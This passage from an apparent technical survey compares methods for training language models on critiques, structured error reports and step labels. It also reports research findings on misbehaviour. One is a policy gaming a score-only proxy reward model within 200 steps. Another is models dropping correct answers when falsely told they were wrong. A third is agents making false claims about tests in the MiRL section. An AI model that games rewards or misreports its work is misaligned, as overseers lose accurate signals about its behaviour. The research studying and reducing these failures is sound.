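The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so SDPO's logarithmic credit for that answer is strongly negative. Most of the probability that the mediocre answer loses goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives often. The student's average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.27, although the teacher's is 0.51.

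Agrawal and colleagues replace the loss with the cross-entropy, −Σ π_teacher(v) log π_student(v). ILF's derivation uses the same expression, with the ideal distribution p* in place of the teacher. A small step on this loss moves the student directly towards the teacher, so if the teacher's average reward is higher, the student's rises. The proof requires that the student is flexible enough to move in that direction and that the partial answers it is trained on stay the same. It also requires that the feedback makes the teacher better on average, so it gives no guarantee if the critiques are bad.

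The DistIL paper also criticizes how SDPO assigns credit over time. SDPO compares student and self-teacher at each token while taking everything before that token as given. Suppose the model begins with "First combine the two numbers", and the self-teacher disagrees only when the plus sign appears. SDPO doesn't penalize the opening words, even though they led to the mistake. The paper's new method, DistIL, adds a term that makes earlier tokens less probable if they lead to disagreement later. It builds on DAgger, an older algorithm that also trains a learner on situations produced by the learner's own choices.

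In the same science experiments, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, against 73.0% for SDPO, and 71.9% against 68.8% with Olmo. The gap was smaller on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was program output: DistIL scored 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%. The proofs show that SDPO can make a policy worse, but not that it often does. In all these science and coding tests, SDPO still improved considerably on the untrained model.

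SDPO did less well when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 738 very hard mathematics problems, with worked solutions as the feedback. On a 2025 competition, the untrained model scored 50.3%, SDPO 49.6% and DistIL 55.3%. GRPO stayed at 50.3% because none of its attempts succeeded during training.

### Training on second attempts or on the critique itself

Song and colleagues call their two methods reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). One of them, self-distillation, trains the policy on the second attempts it makes after reading critiques, and credits each second attempt with its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Neither method compares token probabilities.

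The credit each second attempt gets depends on which average is subtracted from its reward. Suppose one of four first attempts at the pens problem is right, and after critiques all four second attempts are right. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts would give each a credit of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts would give each a credit of +0.75.

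A strict derivation would also weight each second attempt by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for every token in the answer, so it varies wildly, and training worked better without it.

Every token of a second attempt gets the same credit, so this version doesn't locate errors any better than ILF does. But unlike ILF, it also learns from failed corrections, by making them less probable. In the experiments, this worked better than imitating only the successful corrections.

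The other version, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique c from a problem x and an attempt y, by adding the loss −log π(c | x, y) to the usual reward objective. Each word of the critique becomes a training target, so nobody has to convert the critique into a number or a corrected answer.

Song and colleagues suggest that predicting critiques improves a model's answers because, when few attempts succeed, rewards train only a small part of the model's internal representation of the problem, and critiques train more of it. Their mathematical analysis supports this explanation for a simplified model learning from a fixed set of attempts.

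In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, learned from critiques written by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The scores below are for its first attempts, without any critique.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
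| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both versions beat GRPO on every test, but by much more on the puzzles, which closely resembled the training problems, than on mathematics. Giving the model critiques and second attempts during GRPO training was usually not enough to produce similar gains. On Knights and Knaves, a model trained this way scored only 35.2% on first attempts, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the critique.

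The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both logic puzzles and mathematics. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic's knowledge of how to solve the problems, which a critic of the learner's own size might not have.

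### Critiques as training data for a reward model

Stories and research plans have no answer key, and asking an expert to judge every output during reinforcement learning would take too long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use expert critiques to train a proxy reward model, which scores the policy's outputs in the expert's place. The expert periodically critiques new outputs so that the researchers can update the proxy.

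No human experts took part. Stronger models stood in for them:

| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a story of about 1,000 words | Plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal |
| Policy and starting point for the proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The expert model critiqued each output in detail, then scored it out of 100. Training directly on these scores, with up to roughly 100,000 graded outputs, raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton measure each method against these gains, so a method that raises the story score by 19.5 points recovers 50% of the gap. The reductions in expert judgments reported below are relative to the number that direct training used.

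| Proxy reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the prompt-based method, the expert model usually turned about ten graded examples into a scoring guide for the proxy. The guide helped with stories, but the proxy did slightly better on research plans without it. Fine-tuning the proxy to write out the expert's whole judgment, including the critique and the score, worked much better on both tasks.

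To test whether the critiques mattered, the researchers trained another proxy for stories on the scores alone, using as much data as the most expensive fine-tuning run. The policy learned to exploit this proxy within 200 training steps of each update, with the proxy's scores still rising while the expert's fell. The proxy trained on complete judgments stayed reliable for much longer.

The score-only proxy produced a number directly, whereas the other wrote a critique first and could use it to work out the score. The better result could therefore come from what the critiques contained, the extra reasoning, or both. In a related test, the proxy learned from the expert's critiques without the scores and did just as well as when it had both, so the critiques evidently conveyed most of what the scores did.

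*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why judges trained only on verdicts are fragile. Such a judge tended to write repetitive, superficial critiques, using 1,633 different adjectives and verbs across the sample, while a judge that also learned from human critiques used 4,436. A judge that gives stock reasons is probably easier to satisfy with formulaic improvements, although a larger vocabulary doesn't make a judgment correct.

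Ye and Benton's results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The same model supplied the critiques and measured the final quality, and human experts may disagree with each other more than one model's repeated judgments do. The proxy also gives each whole story a single score, so the critiques make the reward more accurate but don't show which sentences account for it.

### Wrong critiques

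RLTF's self-distillation has some protection against wrong critiques, because the reward for the second attempt determines whether training makes that attempt more or less probable. If a critique leads the policy from a right answer to a wrong one, training makes the wrong answer less probable. SDPO has no such check and moves the student towards whatever the self-teacher predicts. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback this way.

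Models give way to false criticism. In tests for *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 each abandoned about 30% of their right answers when told only that the answer was incorrect. They abandoned none when given a critique of their reasoning without a verdict. *MulFeRL* (2026) reports that false verdicts and corrupted explanations each made models' revisions worse. These experiments changed the prompt, not the weights. But self-distillation trains a model to behave without the feedback as it does with the feedback in its prompt, so it could make such mistakes permanent.

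Better critics reduce the risk. Tayal and colleagues conclude that models trained specifically to give feedback consistently outperform a model that critiques its own work.

### Models that can't use the feedback, or use it too well

SDPO depends on the model understanding what the feedback implies for its answer. Its advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two methods' credits helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

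The self-teacher can also become unstable because it is the model being trained. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, the best accuracy was 36.1%. Freezing it at its initial weights gave 48.8%, and letting it change but keeping it close to those weights gave 50.6%.

A teacher model that uses feedback well can still pass on bad habits to its student. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), the teachers' prompts included worked solutions, and the students began to mention "the given solution" in tests where their prompts included no solution.

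Another habit is answering with too little exploration. SDPO's answers to the science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues count this as an advantage because GRPO's answers often went in circles. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that this kind of training can make models that reason at length worse at searching for alternatives. Robert and Qader consider narrowed reasoning the main failure of self-distillation in mathematics. A student may need to try alternatives that its teacher has little reason to try, because the teacher already has the solution.

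### Over-optimization of the proxy

A proxy reward model learns from the policy's earlier outputs. As the policy changes, it produces outputs unlike those, and the proxy gives some of them high scores that the expert wouldn't, a problem called over-optimization. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a proxy without expert feedback became harmful within a few hundred training steps.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measures the same process with a learned reward model, which predicts how well proposals will perform. The researchers carried out the proposals to check how often the model rewarded below-average ones. With a fixed reward model, that rate rose from 18% at step 16 to 55% at step 128. When they kept updating the reward model, it stayed between 30% and 36%.

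Fresh critiques help for the same reason. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with each proxy from successive rounds of expert feedback. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, didn't recover the full gap. The second- and third-round proxies did, because they had also learned from stories like those a trained policy writes.

It is hard to know when a proxy needs updating. Ye and Benton tracked how closely its scores agreed with the expert's, but the expert's scores sometimes fell while the agreement was still positive. Measuring the agreement precisely also took around 1,000 expert judgments. They found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so in the prompt-based experiments they regularly checked the policy against the expert. Those checks and choosing between candidate proxies used most of the expert judgments.

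## Structured error reports on intermediate steps

A structured error report can identify which intermediate step needs to change, which a prose critique of a whole answer often leaves unclear. In REFINER, Paul and colleagues used such reports to train a generator to correct its intermediate steps. When the system is in use, a second model, the critic, writes the reports.

REFINER divides each problem x into two stages. The generator writes an intermediate representation z and then an answer y:

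p(y | x) = p(y | x, z) p(z | x).

In the pens problem, z is the equation 4 × 6 − 5 and y is 19. (Strictly, the right-hand side is the probability of z and y together, and p(y | x) is its sum over every possible z. REFINER works with one z at a time.) All the feedback concerns z, which works well for arithmetic, where a calculator can compute y from a correct equation.

### What a report contains

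Paul and colleagues tested REFINER on three tasks and wrote a separate list of errors for each:

| Task | Intermediate representation | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | An equation | Incorrect number, incorrect operator, missing operator |
| Synthetic logic | The rules that lead from a given fact to a conclusion | Logically invalid rule, missing link between fact and rules, missing implicit knowledge |
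| Moral stories | A moral norm | Contradiction, semantic misalignment |

In the moral stories, a character pursues a goal in an immoral way. For example, Jeff breaks up with his girlfriend by text message. The generator has to state the norm he violated and then suggest a moral way to reach the same goal.

A report has the form ⟨error type, position, hint⟩, where the position and hint are optional. For equations, the report might give the position of a wrong number without giving the correct number. For moral stories, the hint is a verb phrase from the correct norm, so it reveals part of the answer.

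### Training the critic on deliberate mistakes

The critic needs examples of wrong steps paired with correct reports. Paul and colleagues produced them by introducing errors into correct steps. If a program changes 4 × 6 − 5 to 4 + 6 − 5, the report should be "incorrect operator", so nobody has to annotate the example. In the logic task, deleting a rule creates a missing link. In the moral stories, changing "You shouldn't" to "It's good" creates a contradiction, and replacing the action with a random phrase from the story creates a misalignment.

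The critic is a language model with 220 million parameters. It reads the problem x and a step u, which may be correct or damaged, and learns to write the report f(u) by minimising

L(β) = −log p_β(f(u) | x, u),

where β stands for the critic's weights. If the step is correct, the right output is "No", meaning that there is nothing to fix.

On 500 test examples per task, the critic's output was exactly right 69.5% of the time for equations, 95.5% for logic and 77.4% for moral norms. GPT-3.5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 63.5%, 34.5% and 76.4%. GPT-3.5 was good at recognising correct steps but worse at describing the errors in incorrect ones.

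### Training and using the generator

The generator first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the training data, so that its early attempts are not random. The main training then has three rounds per problem. In the first round, the generator learns to write the correct equation from the problem alone. In each later round, its prompt also contains one of its own attempts and a report on that attempt. The loss is

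L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(z | x, z′₍t−1₎, f₍t−1₎),

where θ stands for the generator's weights, z is the correct equation, z′ is the earlier attempt and f is the report on it. In the first round there is no attempt and the report is just "No".

The reports used in training come from an oracle critic, which has access to the correct equation. At answering time, when no correct equation is available, the trained critic writes the reports. The generator writes an equation, the critic reports on it, and the generator revises it. This repeats until the critic outputs "No" or the system reaches its round limit.

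Like ILF, REFINER trains its generator to imitate correct text, but it also includes the report in the training example, where ILF leaves the critique out. The generator therefore also learns how to respond to reports, which is useful only if a critic is available to write them.

### Results

Paul and colleagues trained the equation-writing models on about 3,100 word problems and tested them on 1,000 from SVAMP, a harder set. The table shows the percentage of equations that exactly matched the reference.

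| Training and feedback | Small generator (220 million parameters) | Larger generator (770 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1 | 46.7 |
| REFINER with the trained critic | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| REFINER with the oracle critic | 66.0 | 68.1 |

The small generator and its critic, with 440 million parameters in total, matched the larger model running without feedback. The oracle's results are a somewhat high estimate of how much a better critic could add, because the oracle gave three rounds of feedback and the trained critic gave one.

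In the logic task, REFINER raised the share of correct rules from 90.6% to 93.5% and of correct conclusions from 94.1% to 97.3%. For 100 moral stories, human judges rated 69 of its norms and 73 of its actions relevant, compared with 49 and 58 for a fine-tuned model. The judges often disagreed, however. The hints make it hard to tell how much the error types contributed.

Improving the intermediate steps did not always improve the final answers much. When GPT-3.5 used the critic's reports on the logic task, its rules improved from 14.3% to 21.1% correct, but its conclusions only from 40.6% to 42.1%. In terms of the factorization, p(z | x) improved, but z may have had little effect on the y that GPT-3.5 produced.

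Paul and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the small equation system:

| Version | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| Full system | 47.2 |
| Critic trained on mistakes that GPT-3.5 invented | 44.1 |
| No critic at answering time | 39.8 |
| No critic at answering time, no varied attempts in training | 37.4 |
| No critic in training | 34.1 |

REFINER gained 13.1 points in total. Of these, 5.7 remained without a critic at answering time, so training had improved the generator's unaided answers. The other 7.4 points depended on the critic. No version of the generator was trained on its own wrong equations without reports, so some of the 5.7 points may come from the extra practice rather than from the reports.

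### Noisy critics

Two further experiments replaced some of the oracle's reports with random ones. When fewer than half of the reports in training were random, the generator did about as well as with a perfect critic. When more than 75% were random, it learned to ignore the reports.

Noise at answering time did more damage. A generator trained on perfect reports had learned to rely on them, and when 25% of the reports were random, it did worse than it did with the ordinary trained critic. With more than 50% noise, the feedback significantly harmed its performance.

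The trained critic did better than 25% noise, even though its reports are exactly right only 69.5% of the time. Many of its bad reports were incomplete or partly correct, especially when an equation contained several mistakes. A random report is more likely to make the generator try to fix an error that isn't there.

The generator sometimes failed even when the error report was correct. A report that an operator is incorrect doesn't include the correct operator, and the generator sometimes picked another wrong one.

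### Reports compared with a score

Paul and colleagues compared REFINER with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the same models on a numerical reward. REFINER reached 47.2% with the small generator and 53.8% with the larger one, while PPO reached 31.5% and 48.2%. The researchers concluded that detailed reports are more useful than scores based on automatic metrics.

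The score was BLEU, which measures how many words and short sequences of words a text shares with a reference. It suits equations badly because a wrong equation can share more of these sequences with the reference than a correct one does. If the reference is 4 × 6 − 5, the wrong equation 4 + 6 − 5 shares two of its four pairs of neighbouring symbols, while the correct equation 6 × 4 − 5 shares only one. The small model did worse when trained on BLEU than with fine-tuning alone.

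REFINER also had a critic at answering time, which the PPO models did not. The critic doesn't account for the whole difference, because the small generator scored 39.8% without it. But REFINER's training also repeatedly gave the generator the correct equation as a target, while PPO supplied only a numerical reward.

The comparison shows only that REFINER beats reinforcement learning with a poor reward, not that error reports beat scores in general. A reward of 1 for an equation that gives the right answer and 0 otherwise would have been a stronger baseline, and easy to compute. Paul and colleagues note that rewards based on human judgments might give a different result.

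### Reports compared with prose

In the other comparison, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT solved the problems and then revised their solutions, using either general prose feedback they wrote on their own work (a method called Self-Refine) or a report from REFINER's trained critic. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on SVAMP and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Feedback | SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | SVAMP, ChatGPT | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, ChatGPT |
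|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 74.1 |
| Self-Refine | 67.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 74.7 |
| REFINER's critic | 70.6 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 75.9 |

Self-Refine barely helped, while REFINER's trained critic added between 1.8 and 3.5 points. This is good evidence that a small specialised critic can help a much larger model. It is weak evidence about the form of the feedback, because REFINER's critic had also trained on thousands of examples of equation errors and the general-purpose models had not. GPT-3.5 was a less accurate critic even when it wrote reports in REFINER's format.

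A fair test would present the same judgment as both structured fields and free text. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) describes such a design for machine translation. The design keeps the critic's score, main complaint and recommendation the same, and changes only the form in which the translator model receives them.

The comparison with Self-Refine also can't show which form of feedback is better to train on, because it didn't change the weights of GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. Two later experiments have the same limitation, and their results were opposite. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters diagnose its own failures, without further training, on questions that require combining several facts. Its accuracy was 50% when it reflected in free text and 38% when it had to choose from five error types, although with only 100 questions the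 drop was just short of statistical significance. The model chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports better results with a list drawn from an agent's own past failures. On a set of software repair tasks, the agent solved 70% with feedback based on the list and 60% with free-text reflection. A list that matches the model's own mistakes may help, though a fixed format evidently doesn't improve a poor diagnosis.

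### Newer training on typed errors

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* provides the clearest test of whether error types help training. Its reward model checks each step separately for mathematical errors and inconsistencies before scoring it, while a second version predicts only whether there is any error. Separating the two types raised the score for finding the first error in a solution from 67.0 to 69.5, and the score on a test of subtle errors from 67.3 to 67.7.

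When the reward models guided another model through mathematics problems step by step, average accuracy was 48.3% with error types and 45.4% without them. Nearly all of that gain came from two competitions with 30 and 40 problems, where using error types led to six more correct answers in total. The two versions performed about equally on the four larger problem sets. Error types seem to help a reward model somewhat, but the evidence that they lead to better solutions is weak.

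Other researchers use error types to create training data, as REFINER does. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert a chosen type of error into a verified logical argument and recompute every later step from the false conclusion. For most error types, a symbolic prover checks that the false step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Training a reward model on this data improved its choices among eight solutions, raising average scores from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a reward model for mathematical reasoning using seven types of flaw, including unit errors, skipped cases and long passages with no content.

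Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, come closer to REFINER by training the policy itself, on physics problems. GPT-4o finds the first wrong step and classifies the error, and the type determines the feedback:

| Error type | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Misreading the problem | An instruction to reread it |
| Applying the wrong concept | The relevant law, retrieved from a collection of formulas |
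| Calculating incorrectly | The correct result, computed by a program |

The policy then revises its solution. If the first error in the revision is at step e of n, the reward is e/(n + 1), and a revision without errors gets 1. In a two-step solution like the one for the pens, the reward is 1/3 if the first error is in step 1 and 2/3 if it is in step 2. Training makes the revision more probable in proportion to this reward. Since the reward is always positive, even a wrong revision becomes more probable, though by less than a correct one.

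On five physics tests taken without feedback, four small models scored 11 to 21 points higher on average than the original models with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave much smaller gains or none. But some kinds of error became more common. For the Qwen model on one test, conceptual errors rose from 38.6% to 66.1% of wrong answers. The model gave fewer wrong answers overall, but if those shares hold for all of them, conceptual errors still rose from about 27% to 33% of all problems. Jaiswal and colleagues observe that a model given the right law may still apply it incorrectly.

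The experiments did not include a version trained with untyped feedback, so how much the error types contribute is unknown. Sorting errors by type also introduces the risk of misclassification. If GPT-4o mistakes a conceptual error for a calculation error, the policy gets an accurate calculation based on the wrong law.

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) use error types to train agents that carry out tasks by entering computer commands. They first collected 12,746 wrong steps from a 4-billion-parameter model and grouped them into types, such as "Makes false claims about tests". Training restarts the agent just before one of these errors. The agent gets a reward only if its work passes the task's tests and a judge finds that it avoided that type of error in its next five steps.

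Adding the judge's check raised the agent's score on a benchmark of such tasks from 45.3% to 51.8%. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of attempts on new examples, and a second judge, whose verdicts didn't affect the reward, found a similar drop. The agent received only the resulting reward, not a written report. Tian and colleagues trained each version once. They also didn't try a judge that looked for mistakes of any type, so checking the steps may have mattered more than naming the errors.

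### What a fixed list leaves out

Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their critic models and lists of error types are specific to each task, and that the lists omit many reasoning errors that researchers have described.

The eight error types that Tian and colleagues trained on covered only 52.1% of the wrong steps they collected. Many of the rest were specific to a single task, such as a search pattern that matched too much of a log file. A longer list of types would cover more of these, but each new type would have few examples to train on.

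Even if a list covers the right errors, a model trained on them may miss real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to detect and correct mistakes that a program had inserted into their working. For multiplication, the program could reproduce over 95% of the models' natural errors exactly. Yet one model, Gemma, detected 83% of the inserted errors and only 20% of the natural ones. These models checked their own working, whereas REFINER uses a separate critic, which did improve results on real mistakes. But tests on artificial errors may still overstate how well a critic handles real ones.

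The error categories can depend on which model describes the errors. *GRACE* (2026) derived eight categories from one model's open-ended critiques, then had another model critique the same steps. The share of inference errors classed as "reversed reasoning" was 25.7% with the first model's critiques and 13.3% with the second's.

A list of error categories can be made less rigid by letting it grow. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) keeps all existing categories and adds a new one only when an error fits none of them. The critiques that Maniparambil and colleagues used for self-distillation drop the list but still mark where each error occurs. They quote words from each faulty step so that a program can find it, and their explanations can describe mistakes that nobody anticipated.

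## Correctness labels on each step

Step labels are simpler than error reports because nobody has to write a list of error types for each task. Developers mostly use them to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether the final answer was right.

### How a process reward model scores a solution

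The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained reads a problem and a solution, and predicts a label after the last token of each step. The training loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ),

where x is the problem, sₜ is step t and cₜ is the annotator's label for it. The sum ends at the first incorrect step, because the annotators stopped there. This keeps their work close to that of judging whole solutions. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake anyway.

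An ORM can use the same loss with a different target. In the version that Uesato and colleagues trained, every step in a solution has the same label cₜ, which is "correct" if the final answer matches the answer key and "incorrect" otherwise. The ORM therefore learns to estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, while their PRM estimates the chance that the reasoning so far is sound.

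Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps, which gives the PRM's estimate that every step is correct. With made-up probabilities, three solutions to the pens problem might score as follows:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 + 6 = 10; 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
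| 4 + 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The last solution has a false first step but the right final answer. The whole solution would be labeled correct in an ORM's training data, but a PRM learns from step labels to reject it.

Multiplying the step probabilities slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while two less certain steps at 0.80 each give 0.64. Scoring a solution by its lowest step probability avoids this but made little difference in practice, with 77.6% of the chosen solutions correct, compared with 78.2% using the product.

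### Two uses for the scores

A PRM can be used to choose among samples without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates many solutions to a problem, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues combined this with voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same final answer and picking the answer with the largest total. Three solutions that end in 19 and score 0.5 each would beat a single solution that ends in 5 and scores 0.9.

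Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate task. They had the policy generate 96 possible next steps, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the policy gave an answer or reached 15 steps. They then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions.

Newer methods add step scores to GRPO. One version, from Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, gives step t of attempt i the credit

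Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λ Aᵢ,ₜ(process).

The outcome term is the usual GRPO credit for the whole attempt. The process term compares the step's score with the scores of steps at the same position in other attempts, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the attempt "4 + 6 = 10; 10 - 5 = 5" has an outcome credit of −0.25, and its two steps have process credits of −1 and +0.4. With λ = 0.5, the mistaken addition gets a total credit of −0.75, and the sensible subtraction gets only −0.05.

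### Grade-school problems: similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators checked the steps of 200 such solutions for each version of the model. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the one that counted.

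| Training of the policy | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
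| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to much more faulty reasoning (19.8% against 11.4%). One of the worst examples came from a problem asking how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out 6 masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. Because the final answer is right, an outcome reward would reinforce the whole solution, including these errors.

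The gap in trace error is less certain than it appears from the two averages. The figures are 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators rejected it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rejection is enough. The better result also came from demonstrations rather than step labels.

Only the PRM uses step labels, and its results differ little from the ORM's. Choosing solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM lowered the final-answer error by 0.7 points and the trace error by 0.9. When the reward models also supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better on both measures. The PRM had far less data, with labels on 1,560 solutions, while the ORM had 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,000 problems. But the PRM also started from the ORM's weights, so outcome labels may account for much of its performance.

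### Why an outcome reward model can find bad steps

A surprising result from Uesato and colleagues helps explain why the two reward models performed so similarly. The ORM was trained only on outcome labels, but on a set of human-labelled solutions its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for an ORM than working out the final answer and comparing. In the pens problem, noticing that "4 + 6" is the wrong operation takes less work than solving the problem from an unfinished solution. The trace errors support this explanation. All the solutions measured had correct final answers, so a model that checked only answers couldn't tell them apart, but choosing solutions with the ORM still cut the trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

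This also explains why a policy trained on ORM scores had a trace error of 5.5%, while one trained directly on final answers had 12.4%. An ORM is a learned approximation of the answer check, but training on its scores improved the reasoning more than training on the check itself.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. If wrong steps often led to right answers, a reward model trained on outcome labels would learn to score those steps highly.

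*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect on purpose. Its model, which has 4 billion parameters, reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the last prediction, but careful step labels make that prediction more accurate. Trained on 3,200 solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions. It beat every trained PRM in the comparison, though OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher. A model can evidently learn to judge steps well without step labels from people.

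### Competition problems: a clear lead for step labels

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, and based their largest models on GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The PRM's choice was correct 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

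Sampling more solutions also produces more wrong ones that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples rose, while the PRM's didn't.

However, the large models had very different training data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's data consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

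The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the annotators' place. The small reward models trained on identical sets of solutions with one of three kinds of label:

| Label | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Step labels | The large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error |
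| Outcome label from the large PRM | "Correct" only if the PRM accepted every step |
| Outcome label from the answer key | "Correct" if the final answer matched |

Step labels produced the best reward models at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and those from the answer key came last.

The comparison separates two advantages of step labels. An answer key accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The large PRM rejects many of these even when it labels only the whole solution, which explains why its outcome labels work better than the answer key. Its step labels share that advantage, so the remaining gap between the two label types must come from showing where the first error is. Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so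 learning that one more solution is wrong adds little.

This is the best evidence in either study that knowing where an error occurs is useful in itself, but it comes from training a reward model, not a policy.

### Choosing what to label, and testing on new exams

Labels are more informative when the reward model is likely to be wrong. Lightman and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which must have contained at least one mistake that the PRM missed. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their final answers were right or wrong.

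*Let's Verify Step by Step* estimates that labelling mostly convincing wrong-answer solutions was 2.6 times more data-efficient than labelling solutions chosen at random. The estimate comes from comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results, and the model trained on the largest selected dataset scored slightly below its line. The researchers also retrained the process reward model that selected the solutions during data collection, expecting further gains, but the process was unstable and the resulting models were no better.

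The researchers also tested the large PRM on questions from exams released after the models' pretraining data was collected, to check that it hadn't just memorised problems. For each question, the reward model chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
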